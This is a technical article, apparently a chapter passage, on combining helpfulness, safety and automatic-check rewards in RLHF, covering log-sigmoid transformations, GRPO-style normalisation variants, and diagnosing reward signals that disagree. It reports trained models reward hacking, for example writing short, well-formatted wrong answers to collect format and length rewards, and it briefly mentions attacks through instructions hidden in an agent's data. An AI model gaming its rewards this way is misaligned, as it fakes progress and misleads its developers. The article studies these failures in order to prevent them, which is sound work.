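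The transformation gives less weight to further gains on a property as the answer's score on it rises. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the probability that the answer is not good. For the uneven answer, the slope is 0.55 on the weak property and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small gain on the weak property adds 55 times as much to the combined score as the same gain on the strong one. This also limits the reward for pushing one score ever higher. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies an answer's odds by 10 under raw scores but by only 1.01 after the transformation.

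But well below the reference, the slope is close to 1 for both properties and the rule is nearly a plain sum. An answer five units below the reference on both properties gets only about 1.35 times the odds of an answer nine units below on one property and one unit below on the other. The rule therefore favors balanced answers only weakly if the developer sets references that the policy can rarely reach.

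### Testing it on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on the two parts of HH-RLHF and used them to train a small PaLM 2 model. They counted an answer as a win only if a larger reward model, not used to train the PaLM 2 model, scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they tried weighted sums of the raw scores with nine weights and kept the best.

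The transformed sum produced more wins than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model in reinforcement learning, and also in best-of-n sampling with n up to 191. The team attributes the gain near the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, to favouring answers that are good on both properties. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the advantage grew. In runs with only one reward, the transformation also reduced the use of two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists to seem helpful and telling users to consult a professional to seem harmless.

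The comparison is somewhat biased towards the transformation, because the definition of a win is close to what the transformed reward maximises. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their biases. A PaLM 2 judge also evaluated the runs with one reward, and the transformation did better there too.

The choice of reference mattered a great deal. For harmlessness alone, the team used variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal isn't a suitable standard for helpfulness, so for that property they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their scores. When combining both properties, they used lower references because it is harder for an answer to be good on both. They used the medians for best-of-n, and raised the helpfulness reference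 to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

Those references act as weights. A higher reference for helpfulness keeps its slope steep up to a higher score, so training emphasises helpfulness more. The team raised it because the best weighted sum in reinforcement learning had also favoured helpfulness, at 0.6 to 0.4. A developer who uses the transformation therefore still has to choose a trade-off, though "better than three-quarters of the model's current answers" is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.6.

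Neither half of the method worked alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than using raw scores.

### Are the judgements independent?

The formula for two properties assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. If they aren't, the size of the error depends on the probabilities. When an answer has a 90% chance of being judged helpful and a 90% chance of being judged harmless, the chance of both must lie between 80% and 90%, so the formula's 81% is off by at most 9 percentage points. When each chance is 50%, the formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

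Research on grading suggests that such judgements are often not independent. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score student essays on five criteria and measured how correlated the scores for one essay remained after accounting for its overall quality and each judge's severity. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters showed the same tendency, at least as strongly as the models when both scored the same essays. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the typical correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. The size of these correlations depends on the calibration method, but they are a good reason to score each property separately.

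In the extreme case, both signals measure the same thing. If each gives an answer a 70% chance of being good, the chance that it is good on both is also 70%, but the formula gives 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The transformed sum is then twice the correct reward, which has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

### When two signals share an error

Two reward models can also make the same mistakes, however the properties they score are related. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

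Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for choosing among many answers. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. This assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If each model's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1, the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.5, and K = 64, the limit is 2.9 for one model, 2.5 for two and 2.0 for an unlimited number. Adding models can't lower the limit below 2.0, because averaging doesn't remove the error they all share.

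A developer can't detect a shared error from the scores either. If all the models overrate long answers by 1 unit, they give the same scores as unbiased models would if long answers really were 1 unit better. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between models, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as an exact check or careful human labels.

Other ways of combining the scores don't solve this. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five judges' scores to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Taking the mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting by error covariance each picked one for 13, and the best single judge picked one for 9. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so this test could have detected only a large difference.

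The log-sigmoid limits the gain from a shared error but doesn't eliminate that gain. If both models overrate long answers by 1 unit, the bias adds 2 to a long answer's raw sum. After the transformation, it adds 0.76 if the answer is otherwise level with both references, and 0.06 if the answer already has a 95% chance of beating each. It still adds nearly 2 if the answer is far below both references.

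### Later tests and replacements

The most direct test of the transformation by another team used only one reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on several versions of a reward model's score. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length.

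| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that raw scores caused, but the trained model was still slightly worse than the one it started from. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have a lower limit as well as an upper one, because very large positive or negative values make PPO's estimates unstable. They prefer σ(r − r_ref), the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

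Some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from the KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, while the log-sigmoid's approaches 1, so the same penalty is stronger relative to the sigmoid reward. In the same study, increasing the penalty tenfold also improved results with raw scores. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B didn't collapse even on raw scores.

The sigmoid is also less suitable than its logarithm for combining properties. If the probabilities are added, an answer with 0.99 and 0.01 scores the same as one with 0.5 and 0.5. If their logarithms are added, the second answer scores higher, because the product of its probabilities is about 25 times as large. When the second signal is safety, a developer would usually want the logarithm's heavy penalty on low probabilities.

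Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. With the settings they chose, the harmlessness score becomes

2r if r ≤ 0, and log(r + 1) if r > 0

They added this to the raw helpfulness score and compared the result with a plain sum, again using Gemma 2B and HH-RLHF. A larger Gemma model rated the new policy's answers more harmless in about 34% of cases, less harmless in 11% and equally harmless in the rest. The two policies were nearly equal in helpfulness.

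The comparison used an unweighted sum, so giving harmlessness more weight might achieve part of the gain. The results also depended on the settings. With r instead of 2r below zero, the policy evaded questions so often that it won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons. The threshold of 0 is the same for every prompt, and Wang and colleagues' result with a zero reference suggests that this is risky for a model trained on pairs.

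Fan and colleagues propose clipping scores instead of using a smooth curve. For each prompt, they split all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, find the median of each, and move any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. This prevents any single criterion from dominating the average. They trained Mistral-7B three times with each type of reward and measured its writing on WritingBench, which scores answers from 10 to 100.

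| Reward | Groups ranked entirely correctly | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 75.3% | 45.8 |
| Average of sigmoids | 74.6% | 48.5 |
| Average of clipped scores | 77.2% | 52.2 |

The untrained model scored 43.3. The ranking figures use Mistral-7B as the judge, but the training rewards came from a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. With Qwen3.6-27B, the ranking differences on the same dataset were under a point, yet the trained models differed by more than six. Training with the sigmoid also produced better writing than training with raw scores, although the sigmoid had no clear advantage in ranking. How well a combined score ranks answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform.

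Shared clipping limits make sense here because one judge scored every criterion on the same scale. A developer with two separately trained reward models would first have to put their scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's reference score and dividing by the spread of its scores.

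## Normalising several rewards during reinforcement learning

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, standardises rewards when it computes advantages. A developer with two reward signals therefore has to choose between standardising each one separately and standardising only their total.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward the policy will get and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average. It adds up each answer's rewards to get a total, R, and the advantage of answer j is

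A(j) = (R(j) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover only that group. Training makes each token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger changes for larger advantages.

Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant that all answers to a prompt share, so it doesn't matter here that a preference-trained reward model has no fixed zero. Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem, because it can hide how much better one answer scored than another. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with two answers and two yes/no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages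 are the same.

The same thing happens with a single reward when there are only two answers, because normalisation turns any gap between their scores into ±0.71. Larger groups keep the relative sizes of the gaps between their answers' scores, but every group in which the totals vary is scaled to the same overall spread. A prompt whose answers differ slightly in score therefore moves the policy about as much as one whose answers differ a lot.

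The NVIDIA team also objects that answers with the same total reward get the same advantage. For example, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format. Equal weights treat these two answers as equally good, so this is a flaw only if the weights don't match what the developer wants, which is common.

### Standardising each reward separately

The team's alternative, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), has three steps:

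1. Standardise each reward within its group of answers.
2. Add the results, using the developer's weights.
3. Standardise these sums across the whole training batch, which contains many prompts.

The last step stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the examples below leave it out. The table shows the better answer's advantage in the two-answer example.

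| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Some recent recipes skip the division in GRPO, which also separates the two cases. GDPO differs from both versions of GRPO in how it treats answers within a group. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem. One is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted.

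| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 4 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 3 | −1.21 | −1.29 |

GDPO gives the only correct answer more than twice the advantage of a well-formatted wrong one. Correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group, so its reward has a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it gives a larger result. In effect, GDPO takes a weighted sum of the rewards in which the weights change from prompt to prompt, because each is divided by that reward's standard deviation among the answers to the prompt.

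This helps when the important property is rare, but it also amplifies rare failures. Suppose that later in training, eight of 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct answer, is badly formatted. GDPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.78 and a wrong, well-formatted answer −0.72, so it penalises the formatting error more than the wrong answer, although both answers have the same total reward.

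### Opposed rewards and tiny differences

Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO also finds a signal when every answer has the same total. Their example has three answers, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one property and (0, 0, 1) for the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they state that GDPO's advantages would not be zero. The calculation shows otherwise:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
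|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised first reward | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| Standardised second reward | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards still cancel, as do any two equally weighted rewards whose sum is the same for every answer. If r₁ + r₂ is constant, r₂ falls by exactly as much as r₁ rises, so the two have the same standard deviation and opposite standardised values. With three or more rewards, answers with equal totals can have non-zero advantages, which favour answers with rarer properties.

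The methods do differ when the weights are unequal. With weights of 1 and 0.9, GRPO's totals are 1, 1 and 0.9, and dividing their deviations from the mean by their small standard deviation gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15. Training on the first reward alone would give the same values, so the second reward has no effect here despite its weight of 0.9. GDPO gives 0.06, 0.06 and −0.12, which reflects the nearly equal weights. This example is a better argument for GDPO than the one in the paper.

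GDPO's main weakness is that it gives every reward equal influence, even one that barely varies. Suppose the main reward model scores four answers 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a second signal scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. GRPO's advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, almost exactly what the main reward model would give alone. Under GDPO, all four are zero, because each difference of 0.01 in the second signal cancels a difference of 1 in the main one. If the differences in the second signal are noise, the developer has lost the useful signal from the main reward model.

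The paper also counts how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. A higher count isn't evidence of better training, since adding random noise to the rewards would also increase it.

### How GDPO compared with GRPO

All the rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments are automatic checks. In one experiment, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four answers per question. One reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool names and parameters matched the correct ones. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

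| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is modest but appears on both models and both measures. Some of it may come from giving format more weight, because the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. The team didn't try GRPO with both rewards on the same scale. The difference in range may also explain why GRPO without the division never learned the format. When answers to a prompt differed only in format, their advantages were small compared with those for prompts where correctness varied.

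The mathematics experiment avoided this problem because both rewards were 0 or 1. One rewarded a correct final answer and the other rewarded staying within 4,000 tokens. The team trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition, and the share of answers over the token limit.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
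|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the models much more concise but somewhat less accurate, and GDPO reduced accuracy less. The largest accuracy gap between the two methods, 6.3 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about two problems, because that benchmark has only 30. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15, as expected from the arithmetic, because it still penalises overlong answers heavily after they have become rare.

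With both methods, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to meet the length limit in about 100 steps, while its accuracy on the training problems dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, and the longest answers grew longer again.

The team also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rate was 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on each of four benchmarks. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rate, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

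### Adjusting for correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's summed reward but divide it by something else. They start from a standard identity for the variance of a sum:

variance of R = Σ σₖ² + 2 Σ σₖ σₘ ρₖₘ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k within the group, and ρₖₘ is the correlation between rewards k and m. The last sum counts each pair once. GRPO therefore already responds to correlation. If two rewards tend to rise together, the variance is larger, so GRPO divides by a larger number and the advantages shrink, whereas they grow if the rewards tend to conflict.

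The difficulty is that rewards on a large scale dominate the variance. In the paper's example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and 0.11 with a third, but the third has a much larger scale and accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO removes the scales from the denominator:

A(j) = (R(j) − mean of R) / √(number of rewards that vary + 2 Σ ρₖₘ)

In the example, GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so every advantage in the group is 1.7 times as large under CorrGRPO. This shared factor doesn't change the order of the answers or the ratios between their advantages, and the reward with the larger scale still mostly determines which answer is best. CorrGRPO changes only how much each prompt counts relative to other prompts and to the KL penalty, so it doesn't solve the problem that GDPO addresses within a group.

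CorrGRPO also brings back the tie that motivated GDPO. With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and the better answer's advantage is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, the rewards are perfectly correlated, and the advantage is 1 / √4 = 0.5. Hu and colleagues consider this a benefit, because copying a reward shouldn't double its effect. They are right if the two rewards measure the same quality, but if they measure different qualities, an answer that has both deserves more credit, which GDPO gives it.

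The formula can also produce very large advantages when rewards conflict. For the three answers above, with weights of 1 and 0.9, the correlation is −1, so the expression under the square root is 2 − 2 = 0. The published code adds 0.000001 before taking the root, which makes the denominator 0.001 and the advantages 33, 33 and −67. Under GRPO they were 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15. The paper's appendix notes that the correlations can sum to zero and that the added constant keeps the denominator positive, but a denominator of 0.001 is still small enough to produce these large advantages. A developer with conflicting rewards should set a much higher minimum.

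The coding experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder models and 2,641 LeetCode problems. All seven rewards were automatic, including 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling the reference solution's structure and 0.20 for speed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
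| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every size, and GDPO beat GRPO only at 7B. The largest single gain was on the LeetCode test set, where the 7B model solved 24.1% of 228 problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO.

CorrGRPO did worse than GRPO on other measures. The 1.5B model solved 10.3% of LiveCodeBench problems after CorrGRPO training, compared with 13.1% after GRPO, 12.6% after GDPO and 10.9% before training. The 7B model solved more problems after CorrGRPO than after GRPO, but only 80.7% of its LeetCode programs ran without crashing, the same as before training, compared with 85.5% after GRPO.

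Hu and colleagues also added their denominator to GDPO's batch step, where it multiplied all advantages in a batch by one number, much like changing the learning rate. The average still fell from 48.9 to 48.2, and one benchmark fell by 2.4 points. These results are noisy enough that differences of a point or two mean little. The gain at 7B is larger, but CISPO and DAPO, two other GRPO variants without the new denominator, averaged 50.3 and 50.7, so other changes to the algorithm can produce much of it.

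It is also unclear how much correlation contributes to the gain. With a single reward, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1, so the method is GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues didn't compare against that simpler variant.

The experiment on AI agents is closer to the usual conflict between helpfulness and safety. One reward was for completing the user's task and the other for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data. Compared with GRPO, CorrGRPO improved task completion with a small loss of security. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, a 3B model trained with CorrGRPO completed 84.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 66.9% with GRPO, while 1.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with zero. A 7B model trained with CorrGRPO also completed more tasks (83.1% compared with 80.0%) and let through more attacks (1.3% compared with 0.3%).

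### Changing the weights during training

GDPO and CorrGRPO both keep the developer's reward weights fixed. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that fixed weights can fail badly with GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for giving a correct answer, using the required format, and staying within about 3,000 tokens.

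Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, which earn two of the three points.

The policy had not found the best strategy, because a correct answer that satisfies the other two checks would earn all three points. But its strategy becomes harder to escape as accuracy falls. With eight answers per problem, and if the problems are equally hard, the chance that all eight are wrong is about 9% at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47% at 0.090. When all eight are wrong, the accuracy reward doesn't vary between them, so the policy gets no information about how to answer correctly.

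Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. The weight on reward k is proportional to S · V · P, where

S = softplus(5 · (average of all rewards − average of reward k))

V = 1 + (standard deviation of reward k) / (average of reward k)

P = softplus(−5 · (recent change in reward k))

The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. S gives more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, V to one that varies a lot relative to its average, and P to one that has stopped improving. The method smooths these statistics over recent steps and scales the weights so that they average 1.

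If the averages stayed at their step-40 values, with format and length at 0.94 each, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. A correct answer that failed both other checks would receive a far higher reward than a wrong answer that passed them.

The table gives average scores on three sets of maths problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME), with GRPO as the algorithm unless stated.

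| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| DRBO, an earlier adaptive rule | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, fixed equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, fixed equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

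AMRP raised accuracy above its starting level but lowered format and length by about 25 points compared with fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a better balance, but on the paper's overall score, the plain average of the three columns, AMRP (66.7) is below fixed weights (75.4) and DRBO (80.7). They explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so the model often reached the token limit before closing the required tags and failed both the format and length checks. That trade-off is acceptable for someone who mainly wants correct answers, but DRBO might be better for software that has to read the formatted answer. With the other base model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9 to 18.6, and format and length each fell by less than a point.

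The table also contains an outside test of GDPO. With the same fixed weights, GDPO was 15 points more accurate than GRPO, a much larger lead than NVIDIA reported. PPO, which like GRPO trained on the plain sum, was about as accurate as GDPO, so the collapse required both summing the rewards and GRPO's way of computing advantages.

A much heavier fixed weight on accuracy might achieve some of what AMRP does. The only fixed alternative the team tried counted accuracy double, whereas AMRP's rule would have given it over 40 times the weight of format in the example above. The main results also come from single runs. AMRP's AIME accuracy ranged from 20% to 33% depending on its settings, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Still, every setting beat fixed weights on average accuracy by at least 17 points.

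### Runs in which separate normalisation failed

One practitioner, Verma (2026), tried standardising rewards separately but gave up. His book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had five parts: overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma calls his method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO, but both methods standardise each reward within the group and then combine them.

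| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five rewards, standardised separately | Failed; no score recorded |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
| G3 | Strategy rewards that depend on correctness | No learning; out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | Rewards for the marginal benefit of each search | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them matched Verma's earlier run, which used a single summed reward. He concludes that rewards must be independent to be standardised separately, and that his were correlated because a successful search tends to improve both the answer and its grounding while costing more.

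Correlation alone can't be the reason, because two positively correlated rewards reinforce each other when added, whether or not the developer standardises them. Rewards cancel only when one improves as the other gets worse, as the answer reward and the cost reward do here. Suppose that more searching improves the answer and grounding rewards but worsens the other three, and that each reward is perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, with the amount of searching. With equal weights, the standardised rewards add up to 2 − 3 = −1 times the standardised amount of searching, so the policy learns to search less. If the rewards were added without standardising them, the penalties could be small enough for the reward for a correct answer to outweigh them.

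The number of rewards matters for a similar reason. If five standardised rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, answer quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in the total, whereas correctness accounts for half in NVIDIA's two-reward experiments. Verma's diagnosis that the answer signal in G4 was diluted fits this explanation better than one based on correlation between the rewards.

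However, the runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. One ended because the machine ran out of memory, another crashed, and a third has no score. The baseline was also much stronger than plain GRPO. It scaled the behavioural rewards by how correct the answer was, and it used Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. Verma also doesn't describe a batch-wide standardisation step like NVIDIA's. In NVIDIA's tests, training sometimes failed to converge without that step.

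*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, suggests the opposite. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, using AI judges to score three rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are correct, the share of a reference caption that it covers, and the quality of the writing. The table compares GRPO against standardising each reward separately on three caption benchmarks.

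| Method | DCScore (accuracy and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness) | CapArena (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Summed rewards, GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Standardised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Training on the sum made the model worse than no training. Separate standardisation can work even when rewards partly conflict, as correctness and coverage do, because a longer caption covers more but risks more mistakes. Unlike Verma's cost penalties, though, each of these three rewards measures something readers want from a caption.

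The GRPO captions had also shrunk, from an average length of 131 to 96. Ye and colleagues saw a similar failure when they kept separate standardisation but removed their rule on caption length. Captions shrank to 81 and DCScore fell to 39.0. So separate standardisation was necessary in their setting but not sufficient, because the policy could still avoid mistakes by writing little.

These successes and failures may depend on whether the rewards should have equal influence. Separate standardisation works well when the developer cares about two or three rewards roughly equally, or when the most important reward is rare. It works badly when several minor penalties each gain as much influence as the main goal. A developer can lower the weights on the penalties, but in NVIDIA's experiments, modest changes in weight had unreliable effects when one reward was much easier to earn than another.

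### Learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from automatic checks, and none of these experiments combines a reward model trained on preference pairs with another signal. In the closest test, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's rating-based scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as three rewards. AMRP raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three scores were highly correlated, so there was little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so even these small gains may not be improvements that people would notice.

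If all answers to a prompt pass an automatic check, GDPO gives each of them an advantage of zero for that check. But a learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so GDPO scales small score differences to the same spread as large ones, even when the answers are equally good.

Suppose the true quality of a group's answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 96% of the variance in the reward model's scores is then noise. If those scores were simply added to an uncorrelated second reward with a standard deviation of 2, they would account for 6% of the variance in the sum. Under GDPO with equal weights, they would account for half.

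One way to limit this is to divide each learned reward by its typical spread over many prompts instead of its spread within one group. The rewards would still be on comparable scales, but a prompt whose answers are nearly equal in quality would produce small advantages. However, rare successes would no longer get the extra credit that seems to have helped GDPO in mathematics. A developer could therefore use the group's standard deviation for automatic checks and a fixed one for the preference reward.

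Logging each reward's spread within groups and the correlations between rewards would show, before a long run, whether any of these problems is likely. If the preference reward's spread is often smaller than its known error, or the correlation between two rewards is often close to −1, that is a reason not to use the published formulas unchanged.

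## Deciding what happens when the signals disagree

A fact check may pass an answer that the main reward model scores low, or a safety model may reject the answer that users would find most helpful. The right way to settle such a conflict depends on whether one of the signals is noisy or biased, or whether both are accurate but measure different qualities.

### Finding the cause

A developer can usually distinguish the causes of disagreement by taking a few hundred pairs that the signals rank differently, measuring both signals again, and asking careful judges about each quality separately.

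| Cause | Which pairs are in dispute | Result of measuring again | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mostly close calls | The noisy signal's ranking often changes | Collect more labels or lower the weight |
| Systematic error | Pairs that differ in some feature, such as length | The ranking stays the same, but judges reject it | Correct, replace or cap the signal |
| Real trade-off | Pairs from certain prompts, such as dangerous requests | Both rankings stay the same, and judges confirm both | Choose a trade-off |

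If two signals measure the same quality and identify the better answer in 90% and 70% of pairs, with independent errors, they will disagree on 34% of pairs. If the developer measures the weaker signal again on those pairs, it will agree with the stronger one about 62% of the time. For a reward model, measuring again means retraining on fresh labels. An automatic check usually gives the same result every time, so only the judges can reveal its errors.

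*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, illustrates how noise affects close comparisons. The reward models were most accurate on pairs where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, and became less accurate as the answers became more similar. In a separate human evaluation, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest when the two models being compared were evenly matched.

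Coste et al. (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that training with PPO against a cautious combination of several reward models always reduced reward hacking. Adding a small KL penalty prevented reward hacking without reducing performance.

Combining reward signals doesn't remove a bias that they all share. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites studies in which superficial features such as complexity and assertiveness swayed people's preferences. A reward model trained on such preferences can reproduce the labels perfectly and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold-model experiments measure how well a reward model matches its labels, but not how well the labels match what people want.

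A real trade-off requires two signals that are each informative about a different quality. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset paper, reports no significant correlation between a helpfulness reward and human safety labels. Random labels would give the same result, so this result alone doesn't show that the safety labels are informative. But in *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained models on similar safety labels, and the models classified held-out answers as safe or unsafe with 85% to 96% accuracy.

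Dai and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). Some of the apparent noise in overall preferences therefore probably comes from differences in how people trade off helpfulness and safety.

### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a developer has four candidate answers with reliable scores for helpfulness and safety. The last three columns show each answer's weighted sum of the two scores when safety has a weight of 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 and helpfulness has the remaining weight.

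| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **6.9** | **5.85** | 4.8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.55 | 5.4 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 5.7 | **6.6** |
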